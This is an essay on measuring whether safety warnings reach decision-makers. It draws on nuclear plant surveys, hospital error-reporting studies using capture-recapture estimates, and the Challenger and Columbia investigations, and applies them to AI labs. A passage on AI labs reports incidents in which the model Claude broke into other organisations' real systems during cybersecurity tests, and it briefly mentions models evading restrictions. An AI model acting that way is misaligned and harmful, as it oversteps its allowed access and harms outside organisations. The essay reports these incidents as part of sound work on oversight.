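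Allegations are safety concerns that plant workers take to the NRC, and the number per site in 2010 ranged from 1 to 66. They were most strongly linked to questioning attitude, which includes the statement that personnel promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety. Sites that scored higher on it received fewer allegations in both years, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.48. Morrow and colleagues suggest that employees go to the regulator when they lack confidence in their plant's own processes. A low count could also mean that workers are too frightened to go even to the regulator, but if that were common, sites with worse scores should not have had more allegations.

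Willingness to raise concerns was significantly related to only three of the 11 indicators in each year, while the whole survey was related to six in one year and seven in the other. A typical statement was that the respondent was not afraid to tell a supervisor about a mistake. The results may be weak because workers can be willing to report mistakes at a plant where nobody looks for them.

Personal responsibility did even worse. It included the statement "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and nearly everyone strongly agreed, for an average of 6.54. A lab should ask staff what their colleagues actually do, since it would learn little by asking whether they have a duty to speak up.

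The regulator's inspectors also checked whether employees felt able to report problems. NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors* reports that the agency issued a policy statement on workplaces where employees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. It strengthened its checks on safety culture after the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, was found in 2002 to have degraded. Yet at the end of both 2010 and 2011, inspectors had no substantive issue on record in this area at any plant, even though survey scores and allegations varied widely. Either no plant had a serious problem, or the inspections were less sensitive than the questionnaire.

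The 2011 results are weaker evidence of prediction than they seem. A plant with many unplanned shutdowns in 2010 may have had many in 2011 for the same reasons, and its staff already knew about some of the 2010 problems when they answered the survey. The researchers did not control for the previous year's performance, and they say their data can't establish cause and effect.

In the same study, the nine groups of statements together explained 48 percent of the variation in allegations the following year and 20 percent of the variation in shutdowns. Some of that fit is due to chance, because there were nine predictors and only 63 sites. After the standard adjustment for this, the figures fall to 39 percent for allegations and 6 percent for shutdowns.

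### Why AI labs cannot repeat the test

With 63 sites, a correlation has to exceed about 0.25 to be statistically significant. The threshold comes from

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where n is the number of organisations. For six AI labs, t must exceed 2.78, which requires a correlation above 0.81. No correlation between climate and accidents in either table comes close. Even 13 organisations are too few. Morrow and colleagues describe a study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations whose correlations were in the expected direction but not significant, and with 13 the threshold is still about 0.55.

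If a good climate protects AI labs, with a correlation of 0.24, a study of six labs would find a significant result about 7 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if climate had no effect. Researchers would need more than 130 labs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the link. Any significant result from six labs would also exaggerate the link more than threefold, because only a correlation above 0.81 would be significant. Surveying the same six labs every year would help less than it seems to, since a lab's culture and its problems both persist from one year to the next.

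The rarity of catastrophes is an even bigger problem than the small sample. If none of the six labs has had one, they all score zero on the outcome, and climate scores can't correlate with it. If one lab has had one, the correlation depends entirely on that lab's climate score.

Nuclear meltdowns are also rare, so Morrow and colleagues counted shutdowns and inspection findings instead. An AI lab could likewise compare its teams' survey scores with their records of more common events, such as invalid tests. With sixty teams, the comparison would have about the same statistical power as the nuclear study. The results would show whether the questionnaire works inside that lab, but not whether the lab is safer than its competitors.

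### Injuries and catastrophes

Most of this evidence concerns falls, cuts and broken bones, so it may not apply to the explosions and meltdowns that worry the public. A company can work hard to prevent everyday injuries and still neglect the hazards that cause explosions, as BP did. The nuclear study supports part of this concern. The overall survey score was not significantly related to worker injuries in either year, though it came close in 2011, so a plant's injury rate would have been a poor guide to the rest of its performance.

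However, the same study shows that questionnaires can predict more than injuries. Its significant correlations with shutdowns, errors and other operational problems ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, about as strong as the links with injuries in other industries. The chemical company's records also covered damage to plant and property. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) had already studied process incidents, such as fires and chemical releases, over the year before and the year after a survey.

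None of these events is a catastrophe, though, and it is an assumption that frequent small failures predict rare large ones. The assumption is more plausible when both have the same causes. For example, a lab that fails to catch an invalid cyberattack test may miss an invalid bioweapons test for the same reason. But a record of fixing such mistakes promptly would be weak evidence about a danger that none of the lab's tests covers.

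### Whether anyone can adjust a culture

A deeper objection is that culture isn't a quantity that an organisation can measure and then increase. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the lessons of past disasters to AI, takes this warning from the sociologist Susan Silbey. In a 2009 review, Silbey criticised engineers for treating culture as a technology they could install, like an operating system. On this view, culture grows out of an organisation's history and its distribution of power, and affects which actions seem possible and legitimate to the people who carry them out.

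A good safety culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the decision will stand only if the airline has accepted that it will sometimes lose money to avoid a disaster. Kroll and colleagues also describe Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates could damage the bank's bond portfolio. But the bank wanted growth and short-term profit, and the department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

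This is a strong argument against making a climate score a target. If a lab tied managers' bonuses to the score, managers would have a reason to coach their teams on the answers, and the score could rise without warnings travelling any faster. It is a weaker argument against measuring climate at all, because a regulator can use a score to decide where to inspect without knowing how to improve it, as the NRC could have done with the 2010 survey.

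Kroll and colleagues recommend investigating failures without blame, treating small irregularities as problems, and giving critics independence and real influence over decisions. They doubt the value of appointing an official dissenter, because experiments with devil's advocates found little effect when the dissent wasn't sincere. They also advise organisations to agree in advance which concerns will be decisive, so that people don't have to argue the point each time. For example, a lab could decide that an invalid test of a dangerous capability automatically postpones the release. Outsiders could check whether the lab had followed that rule more easily than whether its culture had improved.

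In a paper on medical organisations, written before these meta-analyses, Westrum said that the link between culture and safety needed more study before anyone could call it definitive. He added that if culture mattered, its effect ought to be easier to detect. The later figures may explain why it wasn't, since an effect of this size is very hard to detect in a small study. They don't confirm his typology, however, because the questionnaires behind them mainly cover safety and management's commitment to it, rather than whether an organisation is pathological, bureaucratic or generative. A lab that adopts DORA's six statements therefore can't cite these results as proof that its score predicts accidents.

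## Hospitals, where more reported errors can mean a safer ward

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, joined a group of Harvard researchers counting drug errors in hospitals. She expected units with good leadership and teamwork to have fewer errors, but the researchers counted more in those units. She suggested that staff there were more willing to talk about their mistakes. If so, an AI lab whose staff report few problems may have few problems or staff who keep quiet about them.

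### Edmondson's drug-error study

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted preventable errors that had harmed a patient and errors that could have. The error rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days across the units.

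Edmondson also surveyed 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied. Units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation was also 0.74 for the quality of relationships in the unit, and 0.76 for how well members thought the unit performed. The link grew slightly stronger when Edmondson allowed for how ill patients were, so sicker patients did not explain it.

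A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey answers, then observed and interviewed staff in each unit and ranked the eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors, except for one unit. The nurse manager of the most open unit considered a "nonpunitive environment" essential. At the other extreme, a nurse described how her manager made her feel "on trial" after she harmed a patient. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) adds that managers of punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those of open units often wore scrubs and told staff about their own mistakes.

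The way investigators learned of each error also supports Edmondson's explanation. If better-led units really made more errors, chart review should have shown it, since investigators can find errors in charts even if nobody reports them. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with those that chart review also found. The second correlation was not statistically significant, though with only eight units, the gap between the two could be due to chance. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report correlated at 0.55 with detected errors, which was not significant either.

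The investigators could count only the errors they detected, so the study can't show which units made fewer errors, and Edmondson doesn't claim that the open units were safer. The study does show that a high count isn't good evidence of a dangerous unit. The teams that most need to improve may also be the least likely to reveal the errors they could learn from.

Units differed even within the same hospitals. Harvard Magazine quotes Edmondson as saying that this is a characteristic of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than an effect of organisational culture. She later developed the idea into the concept of psychological safety. An AI lab should therefore expect its teams to differ, and a company-wide total wouldn't show which teams keep quiet.

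### Hospital surveys and the view from the top

Hospitals can also ask staff directly whether they report mistakes. The most widely studied questionnaire comes from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). It has 42 items on 12 aspects of safety culture, according to *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture*. Three items cover whether staff speak up freely and question people with more authority, and another three cover how often staff report mistakes that did no harm, including those caught before they reached the patient. Most AI labs would want to know about equivalent near misses, but staff's answers would leave out any problems they didn't notice.

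The evidence that these surveys track safety is mixed. *Relationship between patient safety and accountability of nurses in Al-Zahra Gilangharb Hospital* describes a 2010 study of US hospitals in which seven of 15 survey measures were significantly associated with fewer adverse events (cases in which medical care harmed a patient). But Farup (2015), in *Are measurements of patient safety culture and adverse events valid and reliable?*, compared two Norwegian hospital departments and found that the one with the lower average score (3.62 against 3.90) had fewer adverse events.

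Farup counted the events by reviewing 272 patient records, so a reluctance to file reports can't easily explain the result. But a comparison of two departments is very weak evidence about surveys in general, because the departments may differ in many other ways. Vikan, Haugen and colleagues also note in *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (2023) that earlier studies of the link had conflicting results.

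Surveys may be more useful for checking whether managers and frontline staff agree about their hospital's safety culture. Sara Singer and colleagues surveyed 15 hospitals for *The Culture of Safety in California Hospitals* and counted "problematic" answers, those suggesting a lack of safety culture. They expected at most 10 percent of answers to be problematic if the hospitals were as reliable as the best high-risk organisations. On average, 18 percent were problematic and another 18 percent were neutral. Frontline workers gave more problematic answers than senior managers, and nurses gave more than staff who did not treat patients. Only 47.4 percent of those invited responded, so the true figures could be better or worse.

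Singer and colleagues extended the comparison to 92 US hospitals and 18,361 respondents in *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals*. Hospitals with the widest gap between senior managers and frontline workers tended to have the worst safety climates, perhaps because problems persist where managers don't hear about them.

But part of that pattern may be arithmetic. Suppose 10 percent of senior managers' answers are problematic at each of two hospitals, while the figure for frontline workers is 15 percent at one and 30 percent at the other. The second hospital has a wider gap (20 points against 5) and also a worse overall score, because most employees are frontline workers. Both would be true even if managers at the two hospitals knew equally little about what their staff thought.

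An AI lab could avoid this problem by asking managers to predict their staff's answers. If 30 percent of a lab's safety testers say they would hesitate to report an invalid test, and the release executive predicts 5 percent, the executive greatly underestimates their reluctance. The question is easy to add, but it measures only what managers know about their staff's willingness to report, not how many problems staff actually report.

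### Why a raw count misleads

The number of reports is the number of errors multiplied by the share that staff report. A ward with fewer errors can therefore have more reports than another ward if its staff report a larger share of their errors.

| | Errors | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Ward B | 100 | 60% | 60 |

Ward B has half as many errors as ward A but three times as many reports. A hospital director who saw only the reports would send help to the wrong ward. If the director also criticised ward B for its number of reports, its staff would have a reason to report less, and next year's reports might fall to 20 without any improvement in care.

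The same ambiguity affects trends. Suppose a new manager in ward A cuts errors from 200 to 150 and persuades staff to report 40 percent of them instead of 10. Reports rise from 20 to 60, so the ward appears to have become three times as dangerous. Dividing reports by the number of patients or staff doesn't help, because the share of errors reported is still unknown.

### A second, independent count

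The remedy is for someone else to look for the same errors without relying on staff reports. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Let N be the unknown number of errors, n₁ the number that staff report, n₂ the number that reviewers find, and m the number that appear in both lists. The reviewers find a share n₂/N of all errors. If they are equally likely to find an error whether or not staff reported it, they should find the same share of the reported ones:

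m/n₁ = n₂/N

Rearranging gives the estimated total:

N ≈ n₁·n₂/m

The reporting rate is n₁/N, which simplifies to m/n₂, the share of the errors the reviewers found that staff had already reported.

Suppose staff report 40 errors, reviewers find 50, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 50 / 10 = 200, and the reporting rate is 10/50 = 20 percent. Together the lists contain 40 + 50 − 10 = 80 different errors, so about 120 are on neither list.

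The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With 10 matches among 50 finds, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reporting rate is about 11 to 33 percent, so the total could be between about 120 and 360. A hospital could use such figures to tell a ward that reports almost everything from one that reports almost nothing, but not to rank wards with rates of 20 and 25 percent.

The bigger problem is that the method assumes staff and reviewers catch errors independently. Some errors are obvious, such as a tenfold overdose that makes a patient collapse, and both groups will tend to catch them. That inflates the overlap between their lists, so the method underestimates the total number of errors and overestimates the reporting rate.

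For example, suppose that 50 of the 200 errors are obvious and 150 are subtle. Staff report 30 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, while reviewers find 20 obvious and 30 subtle. The totals are still 40 and 50, but the expected overlap is now 30 × 20 / 50 = 12 obvious errors plus 10 × 30 / 150 = 2 subtle ones, or 14 in all. The estimated total falls to about 143, so the estimated reporting rate is 28 percent instead of the true 20 percent. Analysing obvious and subtle errors separately would correct this, if the reviewers can tell the two kinds apart.

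The bias runs the other way if reviewers mostly check where staff rarely report errors. For example, if reviewers read only night-shift records and staff report mainly by day, the two groups will identify too few of the same errors, and staff will seem more secretive than they are.

### What second counts have found

Most studies that check hospital staff reports against a second count of harm suggest that the reports cover only a small part of it. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) started with 498 adverse events that physicians had found in 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals. The researchers searched the hospitals' own systems for matching reports and found that healthcare professionals had reported 10 of the events, or 2.0 percent. Adding patients' complaints and legal claims raised the total to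 only 18.

Staff at the 14 hospitals had nonetheless filed 5,592 incident reports that year that were detailed enough to use. Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues point out that professionals often report departures from procedure, whereas the reviewers were looking for injuries. A reporting rate is therefore meaningful only when both counts use the same definition of a problem.

Definitions also matter in the United States. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the US health department, once estimated in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* that hospitals' reporting systems captured 14 percent of harm to patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Staff had not thought another 61 percent of the events were reportable. They usually reported events like the remaining 25 percent but had not done so this time.

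A later report from the office, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, also covered hospitals' other surveillance systems. The office asked about 266 harm events and got answers from 154 hospitals, according to Advisory Board (2025). Hospitals had missed 49 percent of the events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16 percent.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* lists hospitals' explanations for the missed events. The most common, at 46 percent, was that staff considered the event a known complication or side effect and not harm. Only 8 percent were events that hospitals conceded they should have captured. Hospitals had little reason to tell a government inspector that their nurses were afraid, so the answers may understate fear. Still, the answers suggest that many events go unreported because staff don't think there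 is anything to report.

Information can also stop further up. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* covers 94 events that hospitals had captured. Hospitals were required to report 15 of them to outside authorities and reported five. Such losses compound at each level. If an engineer, a team lead and an executive at an AI lab each in turn pass on 60 percent of the problems they hear about, the board learns of about 22 percent of the problems the engineer heard about (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

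These studies calculate m/n₂ but don't estimate the total. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, a French study of kidney injuries caused by drugs, does both. The researchers estimated that their review of a group of patients had found 75 percent of the cases, while the national database of voluntary reports contained 6.1 percent.

### Counting twice at an AI lab

An AI lab can keep something like a patient's chart by saving a transcript of everything a model does in a test. A review team could randomly sample last quarter's tests and, without looking at staff reports, search the transcripts for invalid results or for models evading restrictions. It would then check which of these problems were already in the lab's log of concerns. In the case of the engineer with the misconfigured cyberattack test, the reviewers would find the cut-off answers in the transcripts and check whether anyone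 had reported them.

Matching requires some planning. Seven of the 21 hospitals invited to join the Dutch study declined, some because their reports were anonymous and did not identify the patient. A lab can record which test a report concerns and still protect the person who made it.

The two counts would be harder to keep independent at a lab than at a hospital. Labs use AI models to search transcripts because there are too many for people to read. If staff also rely on those models to notice problems, both counts will miss whatever the models overlook, and the reporting rate will look too high. Having people read a small random sample of the transcripts would help show how much the models miss.

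As of December 2026, no lab appears to have published both numbers. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case of model misbehaviour for review, and that employees who are overruled on whether to disclose it can appeal to senior leaders. The article describes six incidents but does not give the number of cases employees have flagged.

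Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) provides one side of the comparison. It describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which Anthropic's model Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had known about the faulty setting that gave Claude internet access. If staff had reported none of the three incidents, m is zero and the formula for the total fails because it divides by m.

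Three cases are also weak evidence of how often Anthropic's staff report problems. Even if staff reported half of all such incidents, there would be a one-in-eight chance that they had reported none of these three. The cases don't suggest that anyone hid bad news either, since nobody seems to have noticed the problem. To estimate a reporting rate, a lab would need to count more common problems, such as invalid test results, and ask whether anyone had noticed the unreported ones, so it could tell whether staff were keeping quiet or had no time to look.

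## NASA, where engineers and managers saw different risks

Counting errors twice works only for fairly common problems. When the danger is a rare disaster, there may be nothing to count until it happens. The US space agency NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people on board. The investigations suggest two measures that don't depend on counting disasters. An organisation can compare how people of different ranks estimate the same risk, and it can trace a single warning to see where it stops.

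### Feynman's estimates

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch because O-rings, rubber seals in its booster rockets, had failed. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a single flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have expected to lose only one shuttle in nearly 300 years of daily launches.

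Feynman also gives separate estimates for a failure of the main engines:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall, a NASA centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rank doesn't explain all of the differences, since the two groups of engineers disagreed by a factor of 33. But the Marshall engineers reported to NASA management, and their estimate was 333 times management's. Feynman collected some of his information in informal interviews, and he doesn't say how many people gave each figure or whether they all answered the same question.

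Engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100 per flight and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The shuttle's record before the Challenger accident could not have shown which estimate was right. If p is the chance of a loss on each flight, the chance of n flights without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the 24 flights before Challenger's last, that is 79 percent on the engineers' figure and 99.98 percent on the managers', so a clean record was likely either way. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22 percent on the engineers' figure and 0.025 percent on the managers'. After Columbia, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or 1 in 57. An AI lab that has never had a catastrophe is in NASA's position before Challenger, and a disagreement between its testers and its executives may be a better warning than its record.

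Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding, or they may have believed the figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. Only the second explanation involves information failing to travel upward. Telling the two apart would require asking managers for their estimates in private.

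### Two readings of the night before launch

On the evening before the launch, 34 people in three places joined a conference call, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had asked its engineers about the cold. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, recalls in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that he heard the temperature might fall to 18°F and worried that the O-rings would not work properly. Thiokol's engineers argued against launching. NASA managers at Marshall overrode them and did not pass the objection up the hierarchy, though the rules required it.

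The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes the conclusion many people drew, that managers had suppressed a warning. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she argues that the launch was a mistake made by people who had the information but had come to see the problem as normal, which she calls the normalisation of deviance. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, engineers had tried to fix the problem, and the shuttle had kept coming back. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that on the night of the decision, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA. In *System Effects*, Vaughan points out that every mission had anomalies, so damaged O-rings did not seem as clear a sign of danger then as they did later.

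Feynman's appendix supports much of this. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all. When one eroded by a third of its radius, officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because a ring in a test had not failed until it was cut three times as deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through, which has no safety factor even if it is still standing. Standards for the main engines had slipped similarly. The aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a broken one.

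The two readings are compatible, since news of the erosion had gone up for years and people had grown used to it, while the last objection stopped with middle managers. But the two readings call for different measurements. If managers suppress warnings, a lab should ask staff whether they fear speaking up and look for objections that stopped with managers. If staff have come to see a problem as normal, those checks could all find nothing wrong, because people report it freely and without alarm. A lab would then need to compare its current release criteria with earlier versions and count how often it loosened a limit after a model failed to meet it. In the case of the misconfigured cyberattack test, it should check whether cut-off answers had become a "known issue" because earlier models with the same fault had caused no harm.

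### Three requests for pictures of Columbia

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February. During the flight, people inside and outside NASA made three separate requests for pictures of the wing, which the US military could have tried to take from the ground or from satellites. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces each one.

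| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | Where the request ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the group that reviewed launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle programme manager | Hale asked a military representative on 22 January to start planning, and Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, stopped it |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, on behalf of engineers analysing the strike | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin phoned the military for information, and Ham stopped this too |
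| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-leader of the team analysing the strike | Paul Shack, manager of the shuttle engineering office | Shack replied the next day that the programme was not asking for pictures |

Page's request took five days to reach the military, and NASA cancelled it within 90 minutes. Austin had told Ham about the requests. Ham then asked four senior people whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and all said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike, and later said publicly that she had not known they wanted pictures.

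The engineers took the cancellation as a final answer to their own request, although it was partly a response to Page's. They also heard that they would have to show a "mandatory" need, but nobody could define the term. They wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but couldn't get them without first proving that it was bad. Rocha wrote an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. On 23 January a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the pictures through another channel, but Rocha declined because he thought managers would refuse again.

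The managers believed foam was a maintenance problem. The shuttle's original specifications had not allowed the tank to shed debris, but debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight without ever destroying a shuttle. After a foam strike in October 2002, analysts recommended treating the strike as an anomaly, which NASA would have had to resolve before the next launch. Managers ordered a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's flight. Ham called the earlier case for flying with the foam problem "lousy" in an email, but she was mainly concerned with the next launch. The managers also relied on an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, who expected only minor damage but was not an expert on the carbon panels along the wing's front edge.

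Ham also believed that little could be done about any damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes a rescue and repair scenario that might have brought the crew home. Managers doubted that pictures would be sharp enough, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do.

Yet some bad news did reach the top. When Ham asked whether lost foam could ever endanger the shuttle, Austin replied that it could, and listed the carbon panels among the critical areas. But Ham said she did not know that the engineers studying this strike wanted to see the wing.

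The warning also weakened as people passed it on. At 7 a.m. on 24 January, engineers briefed the manager of the mission's engineering support room, with some attendees standing in the hallway because the room was full. The engineers had found no threat to the flight, but stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that their computer model had only been tested on far smaller debris. An hour later, the manager summarised this for Ham's team without their charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but Ham's questions were about whether the damage was more than a repair job. The official minutes left out the foam strike.

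A lab could trace a warning in the same way, by recording who passed it to whom, when, in what words, and whether anyone answered. For the misconfigured test, the trace would show whether anyone had changed "the score is invalid" to "one evaluation had a settings issue", and who did it. But investigators traced the Columbia requests because the shuttle was lost, so the trace can't show how often warnings at NASA failed to get through or were distorted. To estimate its own rate, a lab would have to trace a random sample of concerns, including those that proved harmless. The board also had logs, emails and meeting transcripts, which outsiders reconstructing incidents at AI labs usually lack.

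### A survey a year after Columbia

NASA hired Behavioral Science Technology (BST), a consulting firm, to assess and change its culture. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) describes an anonymous online survey of all NASA employees and the staff of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a research centre. The survey did not include contractors, who did much of the work on the shuttle. The response rate was 45 percent among NASA employees and 14 percent at JPL.

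The survey had 11 scales, each an average of several answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). BST compared NASA with 222 other organisations, so a percentile of 62 means NASA scored higher than about 62 percent of them.

| Scale | NASA's percentile | Executives' average | Average of staff without a leadership role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation cares about employees | 46 | 3.82 | 3.07 |
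| Upward communication about safety | 62 | 3.89 | 3.74 |
| Management's credibility | 77 | 3.79 | 3.28 |
| Supervisors' fairness | 77 | 3.51 | 3.43 |
| Safety climate | 78 | 4.21 | 3.89 |
| Relationship with supervisor | 83 | 3.52 | 3.58 |
| Teamwork | 88 | 3.92 | 3.87 |
| Ability to argue a position to peers | 88 | 3.85 | 3.93 |
| Relations within the work group | 92 | 3.85 | 3.84 |
| Reporting of incidents and deviations | 97 | 3.72 | 4.08 |
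| Speaking up to co-workers about safety | 98 | 4.03 | 4.09 |

NASA's staff were unusually willing to raise safety concerns with each other, but much closer to average in raising them with superiors. The same pattern appeared during Columbia's flight, when worried engineers at different centres emailed each other but their concerns never reached Ham's team.

Management's credibility had a good percentile rank against other organisations, but its average score across NASA was only 3.33, slightly above neutral. Upward communication had a higher average, about 3.8, but a lower percentile, because other organisations score even better on it. A lab could make the same answers look reassuring or worrying by publishing only the average or only the percentile.

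Executives viewed management's credibility and NASA's concern for its employees much more favorably than ordinary staff did. BST found little difference between ranks on upward communication. Managers were more doubtful than their staff that people reported problems, a reversal of the usual pattern.

Some of the most useful evidence came from people who held back. About 2.6 percent of respondents did not name their unit, and their scores averaged 0.25 points lower overall and 0.41 points lower on management's credibility, which BST called a "red flag". BST also interviewed more than 120 people. After some group sessions, participants stayed behind to talk about barriers to communication or left written notes. BST concluded that people did not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management.

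BST then coached managers at two NASA centres, Glenn and Stennis, and in two departments of the Johnson Space Center. When it repeated the survey there in September 2004, every scale had improved, according to *NASA's safety culture* (2005) in the safety trade magazine ISHN. BST's president told SpaceNews, in *BST project leaders discuss their new NASA report/survey*, that the progress was real and faster than many organisations had achieved.

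One reason for caution is that BST was measuring the success of its own programme. The article also mentions no comparison group. Glenn and Stennis started with low scores, which tend to rise on a second measurement, although this can't explain the gains at Johnson, where scores were already high. Managers' scores rose more than other employees'. BST expected this because it had worked mainly with managers, but managers may also have learned the right answers or become more optimistic than their staff.

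Other evidence from the time was less encouraging. ISHN's *Perceptions clash on NASA's safety culture* reports that when about 100 people in the astronaut office were asked who thought the culture had changed, nobody raised a hand. A show of hands is weak evidence, however, because few people want to be the only one to disagree. Between April and September 2004, the NASA Office of Inspector General (2004) spent significant time investigating allegations that NASA and its contractors had punished employees for raising safety and other concerns. The allegations could reflect continuing retaliation or a greater willingness to report it.

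### Would a survey in 2002 have raised an alarm?

A survey that asked only general questions would probably not have shown what was wrong with NASA's culture. NASA had not surveyed its culture across the whole agency for years, but two of its centres ran their own surveys in 2002, and both identified leadership as an area for improvement. BST says these surveys did not make clear what the problem with leadership was. In 2003, NASA came first among federal agencies in a government survey of the best places to work.

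In BST's survey, a year after the accident, NASA's safety climate scored higher than that of about three quarters of the comparison organisations. The shuttle programme scored 3.95 for upward communication, the highest of the 18 programmes BST compared. BST suggests that this may reflect the attention paid to upward communication since the accident, so the score in 2002 could have been lower. But a middling score on one of 11 scales would be very unlikely to have led NASA to stop a launch.

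An anonymous survey in autumn 2002 might have revealed more if it had asked whether the schedule left enough time for safety work. NASA wanted to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and by late 2002 it had used up all the slack in its schedule. Workers later told investigators they had doubted there was enough time to solve problems properly. In 2004, employees told BST clearly that budget limits were compromising safety.

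Comparing engineers' and managers' risk estimates might not have helped before Columbia's launch. If NASA had asked in 2002 how likely foam was to destroy a shuttle, both groups might have given low figures, because both had watched shuttles survive foam strikes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that both were overconfident. The two groups' views diverged once people saw the film of the strike, and NASA would have had to ask within days to detect the difference.

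### Asking every rank the same question

A lab could ask its testers, team leads and executives to estimate a specific risk before each release. The question needs to name an event, a period and a set of conditions, as in "If we release this model next week with its current safeguards, how likely is it that criminals will use it in a major cyberattack within a year?" NASA officials wrote that the probability of a successful mission was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

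People should answer separately and anonymously, before they discuss the release. On 27 January 2003, an engineering manager summoned Rocha and several other engineers to his office and asked whether they all agreed that the foam strike was no threat to the flight. They all agreed, although most of the engineers involved still wanted pictures. The lab should also ask what people want done before the release, since someone may accept the official conclusion and still want to rerun the test.

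Risk estimates can differ by factors of a thousand, so ratios are more useful than differences. One way to measure the gap is

G = log₁₀(median estimate of staff / median estimate of managers)

A G of 0 means the medians are equal, a G of 1 means the staff's median is ten times higher, and a G of 2 means it is a hundred times higher. For Marshall's engineers and NASA's managers, G is log₁₀(333), or about 2.5.

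Suppose five testers at a lab put the risk of a cyberattack at 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10 percent, and three executives put it at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 percent. The medians are 4 and 0.2 percent, so G is log₁₀(20), or 1.3. If rank made no difference, the three executives would have the three lowest of the eight estimates only one time in 56, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few people.

A gap between the executives' and testers' estimates doesn't show who is right. The executives may know of safeguards that the testers have never seen, and people who worry about cyberattacks may be more likely to become testers. The gap also doesn't show that information failed to reach one of the groups, because two people can interpret the same test result differently. To check whether it did, the lab could give both groups the same evidence and ask again. If the estimates move closer together, at least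 part of the gap came from missing information. If they don't, the groups probably disagree about what the evidence means, or one of them has a reason not to give its real estimate. Senior staff at AI labs sometimes give risk estimates in public, but nobody can use those to measure a gap unless the people who run the tests answer the same question.

Matching estimates from staff and managers are harder to interpret than a gap. They may mean that warnings reach managers, or that staff have adopted their managers' figure, are afraid to contradict it, or share the same blind spot. A lab could check for a shared blind spot by asking qualified outsiders the same question. An independent engineer cited by Feynman put the chance of main engine failure at least three times as high as Marshall's own engineers did.

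## Outside panels at BP and Boeing

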